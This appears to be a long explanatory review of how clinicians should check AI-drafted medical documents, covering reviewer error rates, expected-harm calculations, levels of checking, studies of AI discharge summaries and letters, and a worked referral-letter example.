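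A more benign explanation for the unchecked 30%, Stoiacovici and colleagues point out, is that experienced users may concentrate on the tasks and passages they consider risky and skim the rest. A doctor who compares every dose with the chart but only glances at the sentence thanking a colleague for the referral is using their time well. These users were also wary of AI text, rating their trust in its accuracy at 44 out of 100 on average.

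The survey results don't show whether clinicians were checking selectively in this way or were complacent. Selective checking is safe only if reviewers know where the errors are, and they learn this mainly from the errors they find. The paediatric trial suggests how this could go wrong. A clinician who regularly deletes invented findings will learn to look for them, but one who never notices a wrong abbreviation has no reason to start checking abbreviations. Selective checking probably explains some of the gap, but it would be unwise to assume it explains most of it.

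Line-by-line checking also misses errors. Suppose users check about 70% of outputs line by line. If they find half of the omissions in those outputs, as in the study by Bedi and colleagues, and none in the rest, they would catch about 35% of all omissions (0.70 × 0.50), assuming omissions are spread evenly across outputs.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to accept a false statement because it is in the draft, or to overlook something because the draft doesn't mention it. The reply about the sick child invited both errors by offering a stomach virus as the explanation and leaving out ketoacidosis. A physician who starts from that reply is likely to ask whether it is good advice for a stomach virus, whereas one who starts from the parent's message alone has to ask what is wrong with the child. The same bias affects doctors who consult AI about a diagnosis.

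Biro and colleagues offer several explanations for missed errors, according to Medical Economics. With confirmation bias, the physician assumes that the draft agrees with what they already think. With functional fixedness, they stop considering other diagnoses once the draft has supplied a plausible one. Burnout and workload leave them with less energy to question the draft or consider other diagnoses. The study did not test these explanations against each other, so we don't know how much each one contributed.

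Reliable drafts can make reviewers less careful. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less attentive as they went along because most of the replies were fine. The effect could be stronger in ordinary work. If a GP reviews 20 drafts a day and one in a hundred contains a serious error, they will meet such an error about once a week, after roughly a hundred drafts in which careful reading made no difference. If they miss it, they probably won't find out, so the week will seem to confirm that the drafts are safe. A better model would make fewer errors, but reviewers might catch a smaller share of them.

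Lack of time is a more mundane explanation, but probably an important one. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that rate, a clinician with 20 consultations a day would spend 90 minutes editing. The Romanian users estimated that AI saved them 26 minutes of documentation a day. They used different tools for different documents, so these figures can't simply be subtracted, but they show that thorough review could quickly use up the time a tool saves.

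In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians reviewed notes by g-AMIE, an experimental system that interviews patients and drafts a note for a doctor to approve. The notes were significantly wordier than those by human clinicians, so they took longer to read and edit.

Finally, reviewers can't see many errors unless they have the source record open. Fluent writing lacks the usual signs of haste, such as a half-finished sentence, that might prompt a reader to look something up. A wrongly expanded abbreviation reads like an ordinary clinical statement, so rereading it more slowly won't help. To catch it, the reader would have to suspect it already or routinely compare every such term with the chart.

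### Why a count of edits does not measure safety

Software can easily measure how much clinicians change a draft by comparing the two versions. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025 and reports that researchers commonly measured message length and edit distance. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into another. Correcting "5 mg" to "50 mg" has an edit distance of one, while rewriting a polite closing sentence might have a distance of 80.

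Clinicians can edit a draft and still miss errors in it, so frequent edits do not prove that a hospital's staff review drafts properly. In the paediatric trial, clinicians edited 83% of the drafts but corrected only 24 of the 44 additions and wrong abbreviations (55%). In the study by Biro and colleagues, at least four physicians edited each faulty reply but left a mistake in it.

What matters for patients is the number of errors left at release:

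errors released = errors in the drafts × (1 − catch rate)

A count of corrections can make two clinics look the same even when one misses far more errors. Suppose reviewers at each clinic correct ten errors in every hundred drafts. If those drafts contained 12 errors at one clinic and 40 at the other, two errors would reach patients or the record at the first clinic and 30 at the second.

A low count is just as ambiguous, because it can mean that the drafts were good or that the reviewers were inattentive. Small and colleagues took the smaller share of edits in LLM summaries as a sign of higher quality. That may be right for completeness and structure, but their attending physicians found more inaccuracies in those summaries after editing.

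The content of clinicians' edits is more informative than their number. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 713 edits in 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. The drafts came from two commercial AI scribes between September 2024 and August 2025. Of the edits, 40% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medicines and 26% diagnoses, and some edits fell into more than one group. Changes of terminology (12%) and style (7%) were much less common.

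This is evidence that reviewers pay attention to the clinical facts as well as the prose. Some edits look like clear corrections, as when one clinician changed "Keppra one pump" to "Keppra 500 mg" (Keppra is an epilepsy drug). Other edits made a statement less certain, such as changing "due to" to "likely due to", or added details that specialists expect in a note. Others only shortened words, for example "right arm" to "R arm".

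Guo and colleagues had no recordings of the consultations and did not check whether the final notes were correct, so their study can't show what the clinicians missed. They also sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, which leaves out every draft accepted unchanged.

Some edits may remove useful information. Clinicians in the Irvine study often cut patients' own explanations of their symptoms, such as one woman's belief that hers came from a thyroid condition. Such cuts may make a note easier to read, but they can also remove a clue to what worries the patient. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a Korean test in which six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases, with and without an LLM's help. According to JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, raters scored the LLM's drafts 4.34 out of 5 for completeness before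 physicians edited them and 4.23 afterward. Notes that physicians wrote unaided scored 4.03.

General ratings of quality can also miss the effect of review. The physicians who reviewed g-AMIE's notes consistently corrected its invented statements, and many of their other edits shortened the text. But independent evaluators who compared the notes before and after editing found no significant improvement in the quality of the diagnoses or management plans. Removing one false statement from a long note may matter a great deal to the patient without changing the note's overall score.

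## How can one decide how much checking a task needs?

A clinician can decide how thoroughly to check an AI draft by estimating how much harm it could still do after review, and whether a proper review takes less time than writing the text themselves. Counting the errors that get past review is too crude, because a misspelled street name and a tenfold overdose each count as one.

The calculation below is the standard one for expected loss. The five questions and three levels of checking that follow from it are a new synthesis that nobody has tested in a clinic.

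### Expected harm per document

The harm a document can be expected to do is

expected harm = Σ e(1 − c)h

where e is the average number of errors of one type per draft, c is the catch rate for that type, and h is the average harm one such error does if nobody corrects it before release. The Σ means that the results for all types of error are added together.

The paediatric trial that Yesil describes provides values of e and c for two types of error. Its 58 drafts contained 22 additions and 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations.

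| Error | Per draft (e) | Catch rate (c) | Per document after review, e(1 − c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions | 0.38 | 82% | 0.07 |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviations | 0.38 | 27% | 0.28 |

Wrong abbreviations and additions were equally common in the drafts, but after review wrong abbreviations were four times as common. Extra review time is therefore better spent on abbreviations, unless an addition does at least four times as much harm.

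Some types of error are more harmful than others. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* describes 19 hallucinations in drafts at a Japanese hospital. They included a group of twelve errors, mostly old findings presented as current, and six fabrications, such as a disease the patient did not have. Five errors in each group were major, so the fabrications were twice as likely to be serious.

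A rare error can outweigh all the others if it is severe enough. Suppose that one draft in 500 contains a tenfold overdose, that reviewers catch half of these, and that each does 1,000 times as much harm as a wrong abbreviation. With the harm of a wrong abbreviation set at 1, the overdoses contribute

0.002 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 1.0

per document. The 20 errors left in the paediatric trial contribute only 0.34 per document, even if each addition also counts as 1. Looking up every dose might raise the catch rate for overdoses from 50% to 95%, which would remove 0.9 units of harm. Correcting every abbreviation would remove 0.28.

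These overdose figures are invented, and real ones are hard to get. If one draft in 500 contained an overdose, a trial of 58 drafts would have an 89% chance of containing none. Small trials can therefore measure common errors well but miss the error that matters most.

Average harm scores can hide the same problem. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) examined summaries that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, both now old models, wrote for 100 emergency visits. The errors averaged 0.57 on a harm scale that runs to 7, and only three scored 4 ("potential for permanent harm") or higher. But averaging the scores treats potential permanent harm as only four times as bad as an error that scores 1. Most patients would probably put the ratio far higher, in which case those three errors could account for most of the expected harm.

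### When is it worth using a draft?

Delegating a text to an AI system saves work only if

time to check + time to correct < time to write

Clinicians can misjudge how much time an AI draft saves them. In a ten-week pilot at Stanford, 11 hospital doctors received draft summaries from MedAgentBrief, a tool that runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stanford (2026) reports that the doctors thought they were saving more than ten minutes per discharge summary, but time logs showed three minutes at best. The researchers attribute the difference to revising a draft feeling like less effort than starting from nothing. Less effort is a benefit, and the doctors also reported less burnout, but it doesn't leave much more time for checking.

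Time savings elsewhere have been similarly modest. In Mass General Brigham's *Ambient AI Scribes and Human Scribes Reduce Emergency Physician Documentation Burden*, which covers more than 198,000 emergency visits, AI scribes saved a median of 1.6 minutes per note, about half as much as human scribes did.

A measured time saving also depends on how carefully people checked. In the Korean test of discharge notes, physicians took a median of 69.5 seconds to write a note by hand and 32 seconds with an LLM's draft, according to JUCM. Half a minute is enough to read a short note but probably not to compare it with the chart. If that comparison took another minute, writing by hand would be faster.

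Saving time is not enough to justify using the draft. The expected harm after review should also be no greater than the harm from a text the clinician writes unaided. JUCM reports a comparison of hospital discharge narratives that shows what this requires. The AI narratives contained an average of 2.91 errors and the physicians' narratives 1.82. The potential harm per error was almost the same, at 1.35 and 1.34 on a seven-point scale. For the AI narratives to do no more harm, reviewers would have to miss no more than

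(1.82 × 1.34) / (2.91 × 1.35) ≈ 0.62

of the errors, which means catching at least 38%. Reviewers in the paediatric trial did much better than that on additions and worse on abbreviations. The 38% is only a rough guide, because it assumes that reviewers catch mild and serious errors equally often and add no mistakes of their own.

Until there is evidence that doctors use the time saved by AI drafts to see more patients, "no worse than unaided writing" seems the right standard for those drafts. Such evidence might justify accepting slightly worse documents, but in the study at Mass General Brigham neither kind of scribe increased hourly productivity. The patient with the faulty document is also rarely the one who benefits from the time saved.

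### Five questions to ask about a task

No clinician can calculate e, c and h for every letter. Five questions give a rough idea of the answer:

1. Does the checker already have everything needed to judge the text?
2. Would the checker notice if it were wrong?
3. How bad would an error be, and could someone reverse it?
4. Does another check stand between release and the patient?
5. Does checking take less time than writing?

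A checker may need the patient's chart, but may also need to know how a particular clinic works. Doctors in *Editing with AI* (2025) reviewed LLM answers to questions about cataract surgery in India. Some answers gave fasting instructions that were right for a general anaesthetic but wrong for a local one. A surgeon on that unit would recognise the error, while a doctor covering for a week might not.

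AI-generated notes can also omit the doctor's reasons. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* analyses an online discussion started by a rehabilitation clinician who had received an AI-generated discharge summary. The summary listed the medicines the hospital had started, but omitted the reason for an unusual combination of painkillers and whether the patient, who was taking an anticonvulsant, had had a seizure. The hospital doctor could have supplied this information but the recipient couldn't, so the doctor who made the decisions is a better checker than a colleague who only has the paperwork.

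A checker can have the necessary information and still miss an error. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated system to look for errors in 1,570 draft replies to patients. The 132 drafts that clinicians had used contained an average of 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 in the unused drafts. The unused drafts more often had the wrong patient's name or left a question unanswered. But a few subtler errors were slightly more common in the drafts that clinicians used, including a failure to tell the patient to seek urgent care (by 1.1 percentage points) and advice that didn't follow guidelines (by 0.9 points). This is weak evidence, because one percentage point of 132 drafts is only one or two messages, but it fits the results on planted errors, where physicians missed two emergencies.

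The harm from an error depends on what people will do with the text. One of the 50 LLM drafts in the Korean test described procedures that had not taken place. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* discusses this result and concludes that fabricated facts are unacceptable in forensic reports, which courts may use to decide whether to detain someone. The harm also depends on whether the error can be undone. A phone call can correct a wrong appointment time, but a wrong dose can't be taken back once the patient has swallowed it. A false diagnosis is only partly reversible, because staff can delete it from the record but may not find every letter that has repeated it.

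A later check reduces the harm from a missed error only if the person doing it can see the problem. A pharmacist will probably question a dose ten times too high, but is unlikely to question a normal dose of a drug that the doctor stopped yesterday unless they have the ward chart. For replies to patients, the patient is often the only later check.

The time question comes last because the answer depends on how much checking the other four call for.

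### Three levels of checking

The questions lead to three levels of checking, each of which includes the one before:

1. Read the draft against the source record.
2. Also look up named facts in a second authoritative source.
3. Also form your own judgement before you see the AI's.

The starting level depends on what the checker already has. Text that only restates the source record needs the first level of checking, and general medical facts need the second. If the text offers a judgement the clinician hasn't yet made, such as a diagnosis, looking things up isn't enough. A list of possible causes can leave out the patient's actual condition even when every condition on it can cause the symptom.

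The table takes one task at each level. Methotrexate is a drug for rheumatoid arthritis that patients take once a week.

| Question | Letter drafted from the clinician's dictation | Leaflet for a patient starting methotrexate | List of possible causes of breathlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has everything needed? | Yes, in the dictation and chart | The prescribed dose, but perhaps not every interaction | The patient's findings, but not the answer |
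| Would notice an error? | Usually, with both texts open | Not a plausible but false warning | Not a cause missing from the list |
| How bad, how reversible? | Mostly correctable by a second letter | Taking it daily by mistake can be fatal | A missed blood clot in the lung can be fatal |
| Another check? | The doctor who receives it | Perhaps a pharmacist | Perhaps later tests, if someone orders them |
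| Quicker than writing? | Usually, if the letter is long | Yes, if there are few facts to look up | No, because the clinician must still think it through |
| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The clinician can check the dose and the day of the week in the leaflet against the prescription. The prescription doesn't cover which antibiotics to avoid or how often to have blood tests, so the clinician looks those up.

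For the breathless patient, the clinician writes down the likely and the dangerous causes before opening the AI's list, because a clinician who reads the list first may never think of a cause it leaves out. This takes as long as working without AI, but it adds a second set of ideas.

A task may need more checking if a mistake could cause serious harm or if no later check would catch it. A doctor may be sure of a child's morphine dose from memory, but a mistake could stop the child breathing, and there may be nobody to catch it between the prescription and the first dose. Looking up the dose takes less than a minute, so it is worth doing even though the doctor expects to be right. The spelling of a letter's sign-off doesn't need looking up, because the doctor already knows it and a mistake would do no harm.

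If checking the text to the required level takes longer than writing it, the clinician should write it themselves rather than reduce the checking to make delegation look worthwhile.

### How this compares with published frameworks

*Artificial Intelligence* sets out the 2025 AI Safer Practice Framework from Medical Protection, an organisation that supports doctors facing claims and complaints. The framework consists of two checklists, INFORMED for decisions at the point of care and RECORDS for what to document afterwards. In one step, clinicians compare the AI's output with the patient's symptoms, history and test results, which overlaps with the first level of checking.

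The framework sorts AI output into five categories (diagnostic, predictive, simulative, analytical and assistive) but doesn't rank tasks by risk. A draft letter doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. The framework has clinicians follow the same steps for every task, which is simple to teach but doesn't show them where to focus their limited time.

Other frameworks sort AI systems by how much they may do alone. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, places AI on a spectrum from assistive to autonomous. It lists note taking, triage and chatbots together as administrative and operational tools. The risk of an error can't be judged from that grouping, since the false diabetes diagnosis in London also came from a tool for handling paperwork.

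Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (2026), come closer to a risk ranking. They would limit an AI system by the patients and situations it covers, the actions it may take and the risk of the decision. A system that monitors patients after surgery could retrieve their blood results by itself but would have to consult a clinician before changing a dose. Their proposal is a viewpoint that nobody has tested in trials. It covers when a human must approve something but not what that human should compare the output with, which the three levels are meant to specify.

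AHRQ suggests asking questions about the tool, such as how accurate it is, whether it works less well for some patients and whether it is prone to hallucinations. The answers would help a clinician estimate e, the number of errors per draft. But the same tool can draft a thank-you letter and a medication plan, so a clinician would still need to consider the task.

All of these frameworks rely on people. In *To err is human*, Raj Rattan, who designed Medical Protection's framework, questions this reliance, arguing that a tired or biased clinician could eventually introduce errors into an otherwise reliable AI system. He doesn't think this point has arrived. If it does, the calculation will need to include the errors that reviewers add, and some drafts may be safer with less editing.

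### What if one document needs several levels?

Assigning a whole clinical document to one level of checking rarely works, because most documents contain more than one kind of statement. With a discharge summary, nobody would look up the drug warnings at the lowest level, while at the highest the doctor would spend time deliberating over the date of admission.

Individual statements, rather than whole documents, should be sorted by the level of checking they need. In a discharge summary, the date of admission belongs at the first level and a drug warning at the second, but "Repeat the chest X-ray in six weeks" could belong at the first or the third. It belongs at the first if the doctor decided this on the ward round, because the chart will record that decision. If the model added it, it belongs at the third, because the doctor has to decide whether the patient needs an X-ray.

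Doctors may find it hard to independently judge a recommendation the AI has added to a draft once they have seen it. They can avoid this by deciding on the diagnosis and plan before opening the draft, then treating any recommendation that isn't in their plan as a new suggestion. This might take a few seconds for a patient the doctor knows well.

A serious weakness of sorting statements is that it can't catch omissions. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that scribes most often left out patients' social circumstances and worries, normal findings and the symptoms patients reported. It recommends paying particular attention to these, although it describes a full review as ideal. To find omissions, the checker has to start from the source record and confirm that each important point appears in the draft.

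## Can notes, letters and discharge summaries be delegated?

Clinicians can delegate most of the writing in these documents if the person checking the draft treated the patient and has the source record open. Clinic letters, referral letters, letters to insurers and discharge summaries mostly restate what someone has already seen, decided or written down, so the first level of checking is enough for most of their sentences. The same is true of consultation notes, though about three in ten of the scribes' notes in the audit by Fox and colleagues contained an error.

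### Where the source record falls short

A long hospital stay can produce more text than anyone is likely to read. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Goldsmith, 2026) describes a test of GPT-4 on 52 stays at a group of London hospitals. For some stays, the notes and instructions together exceeded the model's limit of 128,000 tokens (fragments of words), which is roughly 96,000 English words, or more than six hours of reading. The researchers split these records into five pieces, had GPT-4 remove the repetition, and joined the pieces back together. Any fact lost in that step could not appear in the summary.

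A doctor who looked after the patient throughout doesn't need to read the whole record, because they remember the main events and can look up the details. But several teams usually share a patient's care, and the doctor on duty on the last day often writes the summary. If that doctor only met the patient the day before, they can confirm that a sentence in the draft matches a note, but they may not know that the draft leaves out the worst night of the stay.

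The chart may also lack the reasons for a decision or contain text that another AI system wrote. Both problems are harder to solve than the chart's length, because reading more of it doesn't help.

### Quality ratings and chart checks

Most studies of AI discharge summaries ask doctors to rate them without knowing whether a doctor or an AI wrote them. These ratings show whether a summary is readable and seems adequate, but they are a poor test of whether it is true and complete unless the raters also compare it with the patient's chart.

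*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), the University of California, San Francisco study whose error counts JUCM reported, compared the narrative part of summaries written by GPT-4 Turbo and by physicians. Twenty-two senior physicians rated both versions for 100 admissions of three to six days. Overall quality was about the same (3.67 out of 5 for the LLM and 3.77 for the physicians), and the raters had no clear preference. They found the LLM's narratives more concise and coherent but less comprehensive.

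The 14 hospital doctors among the raters also checked each narrative against all the notes from the stay.

| Errors per narrative | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Total | 2.91 | 1.82 |

The LLM's narratives contained 60% more errors than the physicians', although the two were rated equally good in the same study. Most of the extra errors were omissions, which a reader can't see without the chart. The small difference in hallucinations could be due to chance, and some of the physicians' "hallucinations" may be true facts missing from the notes.

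The potential for harm was low in both groups. On a scale from 0 to 7, where 1 means mild distress or inconvenience, whole narratives averaged 0.84 for the LLM and 0.36 for the physicians. Only one narrative, written by the LLM, scored 4 or higher. These were short stays, though, and a model may omit more from a longer record. GPT-4 Turbo is also an old model, so current models may make fewer errors.

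A larger Dutch study, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026), compared physicians' summaries for 292 patients discharged from a Groningen hospital in April 2025 with unedited GPT-4o summaries for the same patients. Two clinicians rated each pair, scoring GPT-4o's summaries lower for completeness, higher for conciseness and about the same for correctness. Both raters would have trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries in routine care, compared with 85.3% of GPT-4o's.

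The study doesn't mention whether the raters checked the chart. Without the chart, they could notice where two summaries of the same stay disagreed, but not an event that both left out. The equal scores for correctness are therefore weaker evidence than the error counts from San Francisco. The gap in trust is probably more informative, since it appeared even though the LLM's text read well.

The most favourable result comes from a study of 1,294 real hospital stays that Imperial College London describes on its website. Half had a summary written by GPT-4o-mini and half kept the clinician's original. Twelve doctors, who didn't know which were which, would have approved 92% of the AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians'. They also rated the AI summaries as less likely to contain harmful errors or gaps.

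Imperial doesn't say whether the doctors compared the summaries with the records. It cites a paper in *JMIR AI*, but the Imperial team's paper there is the much smaller study by Goldsmith, in which doctors would have signed eight of nine test summaries. Without published methods for the larger study, the 92% is best treated as provisional. The 70% suggests that many summaries now in use are poor, so an LLM's summary may be better than one a tired junior doctor wrote at the end of a shift and still not be especially accurate.

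Other comparisons have favoured clinicians. *Exploring the Potential of ChatGPT for the Summarization of Patient Medical Histories* (Karino, So and colleagues, 2025) compared 68 ChatGPT discharge summaries with those of junior residents in Tokyo, and the residents' were better in quality, factuality and completeness. ChatGPT had worked from interim summaries rather than the full notes, which may explain some of the difference. In *Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT‐4o in critical clinical dimensions*, three raters scored clinicians' histories of 20 children with orthopaedic problems at 5.2 on average and ChatGPT-4o's at 4.5. The widest gap was in how well the histories described the accident.

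### Does editing improve the draft?

Nobody should release unedited summaries, so the more important comparison is between an edited draft and a document a clinician wrote alone. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomised trial of this comparison in the eye department of Kyoto University Hospital. Seventeen physicians each prepared a discharge summary and a referral letter for six invented patients. Eight edited drafts by CocktailAI, which ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and nine wrote from scratch. Specialists then scored the documents out of 10.

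| Document | Unedited draft | Written from scratch | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.0 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| Referral letter | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.0 |

The AI drafts were worse than documents physicians wrote from scratch, but better once other physicians had edited them. In the main analysis, this final advantage was statistically significant only for referral letters. Each case had one scorer, a specialist who in three of the six cases had helped to invent the patient's record, which probably made errors easier to spot. But the specialists also correctly identified 76% of the summaries written from scratch, so they may have had some idea which documents began as AI drafts. The department had helped to develop CocktailAI.

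Editing an LLM draft of a summary took about a minute less than writing one from scratch. Editing a draft referral letter took about 53 seconds longer than writing one, which took just under three minutes. Neither difference was statistically significant. Takayama and colleagues suggest that rigid templates suit summaries better than letters, which vary more between doctors. Short letters also take less writing, so a draft can save less time. If the result holds up, LLM drafts would improve short referral letters but not make them faster to produce.

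Editing improved quality less in the Korean emergency study, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*. It raised the notes' scores for conciseness from 3.98 to 4.23 out of 5, but correctness fell slightly, from 4.45 to 4.38, and completeness also fell. The edited notes still scored higher on every measure than notes physicians wrote without the LLM.

The quality of the drafts may account for the different results. The Korean team had trained its model, a version of Llama 3, on 592 of the hospital's own cases, so its drafts had fewer faults to correct and more useful content that physicians could cut. The physicians had also written up each case themselves about an hour before editing its draft, and that familiarity must have helped them edit quickly and well. Editing the drafts roughly halved their writing time, but a doctor would probably save less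 on a patient they had not already written up.

### Discharge summaries on the ward

In the ten-week pilot of MedAgentBrief at Stanford, doctors used the tool's text in 57% of 384 discharges, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). Of the 100 unedited drafts on which they gave detailed feedback, 25 left something out, 20 contained an inaccuracy and two contained made-up information. The doctors saw no potential for harm in 88 drafts and thought one was likely to cause moderate harm. Independent reviewers later decided that this draft posed no risk, according to MacKenzie's *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*.

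These figures depend on what busy doctors noticed and chose to report. They gave feedback on 40% of the drafts they used but only 7% of those they didn't use, so the sample may be missing many of the worst drafts.

MedAgentBrief omitted some facts because the model didn't recognise that they mattered. Other omissions concerned events that took place after the tool had written its overnight draft, or laboratory and pathology results that the hospital stored outside the clinical notes. A better model would have missed those too. The tool linked every statement to the note it came from, which makes additions and alterations easier to find. But the links can't reveal information that the tool never read, so the doctor needs to check the final day's events and the results system separately.

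Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption*, report a nine-week pilot at a Dutch academic hospital, where 25 residents and physician assistants generated 379 drafts. They copied text from the draft in 58.5% of admissions, but the researchers could trace LLM text in only 29.1% of the final letters. The clinicians may have thoroughly corrected the rest of the copied text, rewritten it in their own style or decided not to use it. 87% of users said that they saved time, though the researchers acknowledge that they can't yet measure this accurately. Adoption on this scale is good evidence that clinicians find the drafts convenient, but it is little evidence of how accurate the final letters were.

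### Clinic, referral and insurance letters

There is much less evidence on letters. *Large language models and artificial intelligence for generating, simplifying, and enhancing outpatient clinic letters* (Sheldon, Wadodkar and colleagues, 2026) searched five databases up to November 2025 and found only seven studies, two of which used real letters. It rates the certainty of the evidence as very low and supports using LLMs for clinic letters only in supervised experiments and quality-improvement projects.

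Across these studies, the accuracy or completeness of the letters ranged from 10% to 100%. Much of this spread reflects the source material the model was given. The lowest figure comes from a 2023 test in which ChatGPT-3.5 wrote letters about invented skin cancer cases, and the highest from a 2025 study in which ChatGPT-4 reworded 23 finished letters that already contained every fact. In a 2024 test, ChatGPT-4 and an older version turned simulated orthopaedic notes into letters and added details that weren't in the notes, such as a date for removing a plaster cast, which a patient might well act on.

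Clinicians leave things out of letters too. Farooq and colleagues (2025), one of the seven studies, recorded doctors acting out four dermatology consultations. Letters by ChatGPT-4o contained 93% of the relevant information, letters by Heidi 85%, and letters by clinicians 59%. Four consultations are far too few to settle the matter, but the result is plausible because doctors dictating a letter often leave out what they think the reader doesn't need.

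The review excluded referral letters. The Kyoto trial is the most useful evidence on them because it compared edited drafts with doctors' own letters. In *Completeness and Quality of Neurology Referral Letters*, Rattananan (2025) had GPT-4o write 50 letters, ten for each of five standard scenarios. A doctor qualified in both neurology and family medicine scored them. Standard scenarios are short and tidy, so this design can test how well a model writes a referral but not how often it would misread a real chart.

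There seem to be no measured error rates for letters to insurers. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* includes an online discussion about prompts for prior-authorisation letters, in which clinicians ask an insurer to approve payment for a treatment in advance. The person who started the discussion had told the model to flag missing information rather than fill gaps with assumptions, and others warned that the model could still invent facts. The instruction is sensible, especially because these letters are meant to persuade. A model could easily turn "tried one drug briefly" into "has not responded to standard treatment", which might help win approval but would be false. The clinician should check every past treatment, date and result against the chart, and look up the insurer's current criteria.

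### Reasons that never reach the page

A summary can list every drug correctly and still leave the next doctor unable to continue the treatment if it doesn't explain why the patient is taking them. For example, the rehabilitation clinician's AI summary listed painkillers without the reasons for them.

*Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* analyses 64 public Reddit threads, but its evidence that AI summaries lose clinical reasoning comes mainly from the thread in this example. Its test case is the discharge of newborn babies, although it includes no observations of AI systems in neonatal care. The paper offers a convincing explanation of how clinical reasoning gets lost, but it can't show how common the problem is.

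In one of the neonatal threads, a parent described a doctor who wanted to remove a baby's feeding tube until the nurses persuaded the doctor to leave it in for one more day. The nurses had presumably watched the baby feed. If nobody wrote down their argument, an LLM's summary of the chart could show only that the tube stayed in for another day. A reviewer who wanted to know why would have to ask the nurses. As a contributor to the rehabilitation thread pointed out, a generated summary can be no better than the notes it draws on.

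Sometimes the reason is in the notes but the model leaves it out. Another contributor, who used self-hosted models for discharge summaries, said that the models tended to strip out detail, which the clinician then had to put back, but that they still saved time.

A model can also make up a reason for a treatment change. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries of simulated primary care electronic health records*, an AI summary attributed an increase in a patient's diabetes medicine to "worsening control". The doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the starting dose of metformin, and the repeat blood test hadn't yet been done. The drug and the increase were both correct, so checking only the medicines would have missed the error. The next doctor might believe that the diabetes was getting worse and add a second drug.

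The simplest remedy is for clinicians to say or write the reason when they make the decision ("stopping this because of the bleeding risk"), so that the AI can include it in the draft. Otherwise they should write the reason into the draft themselves. One physician in the Reddit study gave up AI scribes partly because writing the note was when they organised and checked their own thinking. A doctor who delegates the whole note may never do that thinking, and then there is no reasoning to include in the summary.

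### When the chart already contains AI text

Checking a draft against the chart works only if the chart is accurate. As more notes begin as AI drafts, LLMs will increasingly summarise text that other LLMs wrote. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested how this affects later summaries. They took 300 hospital records that predate LLMs, added AI-written text, and had other models write the hospital course from the altered records.

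In one experiment, researchers added summaries of earlier notes, written by Qwen3.8-27B, until they made up 5% to 50% of each record. For comparison, they added the same amount of text copied from the human notes, or standard boilerplate. Qwen, which also judged the results, rated the accuracy of the resulting hospital course 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale when half the record was AI summaries than when half was copied snippets. The effect is modest, about half the ordinary variation between runs of the same model, but all seven models that read the records produced hospital courses less like the ones doctors had written. Text that Qwen had only reworded did no harm, so the problem was the content of the AI summaries rather than their style.

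The other experiment is more worrying for anyone who reviews drafts. The researchers added a diagnosis to an existing note, describing it only as possible. They then counted how often it appeared in the summary of that record but not in the summary of the same record without it. Gemma 4, the main model they tested, carried over 24.6% of diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main illness and 16.1% of unrelated ones. It still described them as possible nearly every time, and the usual quality scores did not change.

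A clinician on the team reviewed 24 of these cases and judged only 14 of the inserted diagnoses to be unsupported. Seven of those reappeared in the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to prompt unnecessary tests or change the patient's treatment. The numbers are small, the notes were artificial, and the researchers tested only open-weight models, so the rates may not apply to the products hospitals buy.

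The problem would remain even at lower rates, because a draft that repeats an error from the chart agrees with the chart. A reviewer who checks the draft against the chart relies on the same error, so the check isn't independent. If an LLM had summarised the London man's record after his false diabetes diagnosis went in, the summary would probably have included diabetes, and a careful doctor would have found the entry to support it. For an important diagnosis or drug, the doctor needs to go back to the blood result, the original hospital letter or the patient.

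### A referral letter, line by line

In this invented example, a GP sees a tired, anaemic 67-year-old woman, and an LLM drafts a referral to a bowel clinic from the transcript and the chart. Apixaban prevents blood clots, and naproxen is an anti-inflammatory painkiller.

| Line in the draft | Check against | What the GP finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. She takes apixaban 5 mg twice a day. | Chart | Correct |
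| 2. Her haemoglobin has fallen from 128 to 96 g/L since March. | Chart (the laboratory results) | Correct |
| 3. She has been tired for three months. | Consultation | She said three weeks |
| 4. She has no family history of bowel cancer. | Consultation | Nobody asked |
| 5. Her abdomen was normal on examination. | Consultation | Correct |
| 6. I stopped her naproxen because of indigestion. | Consultation and the GP's own reasons | The GP stopped it because it adds to the bleeding risk from apixaban |
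| 7. She meets the criteria for an urgent cancer referral. | Second authoritative source | The GP has to look up the current criteria |
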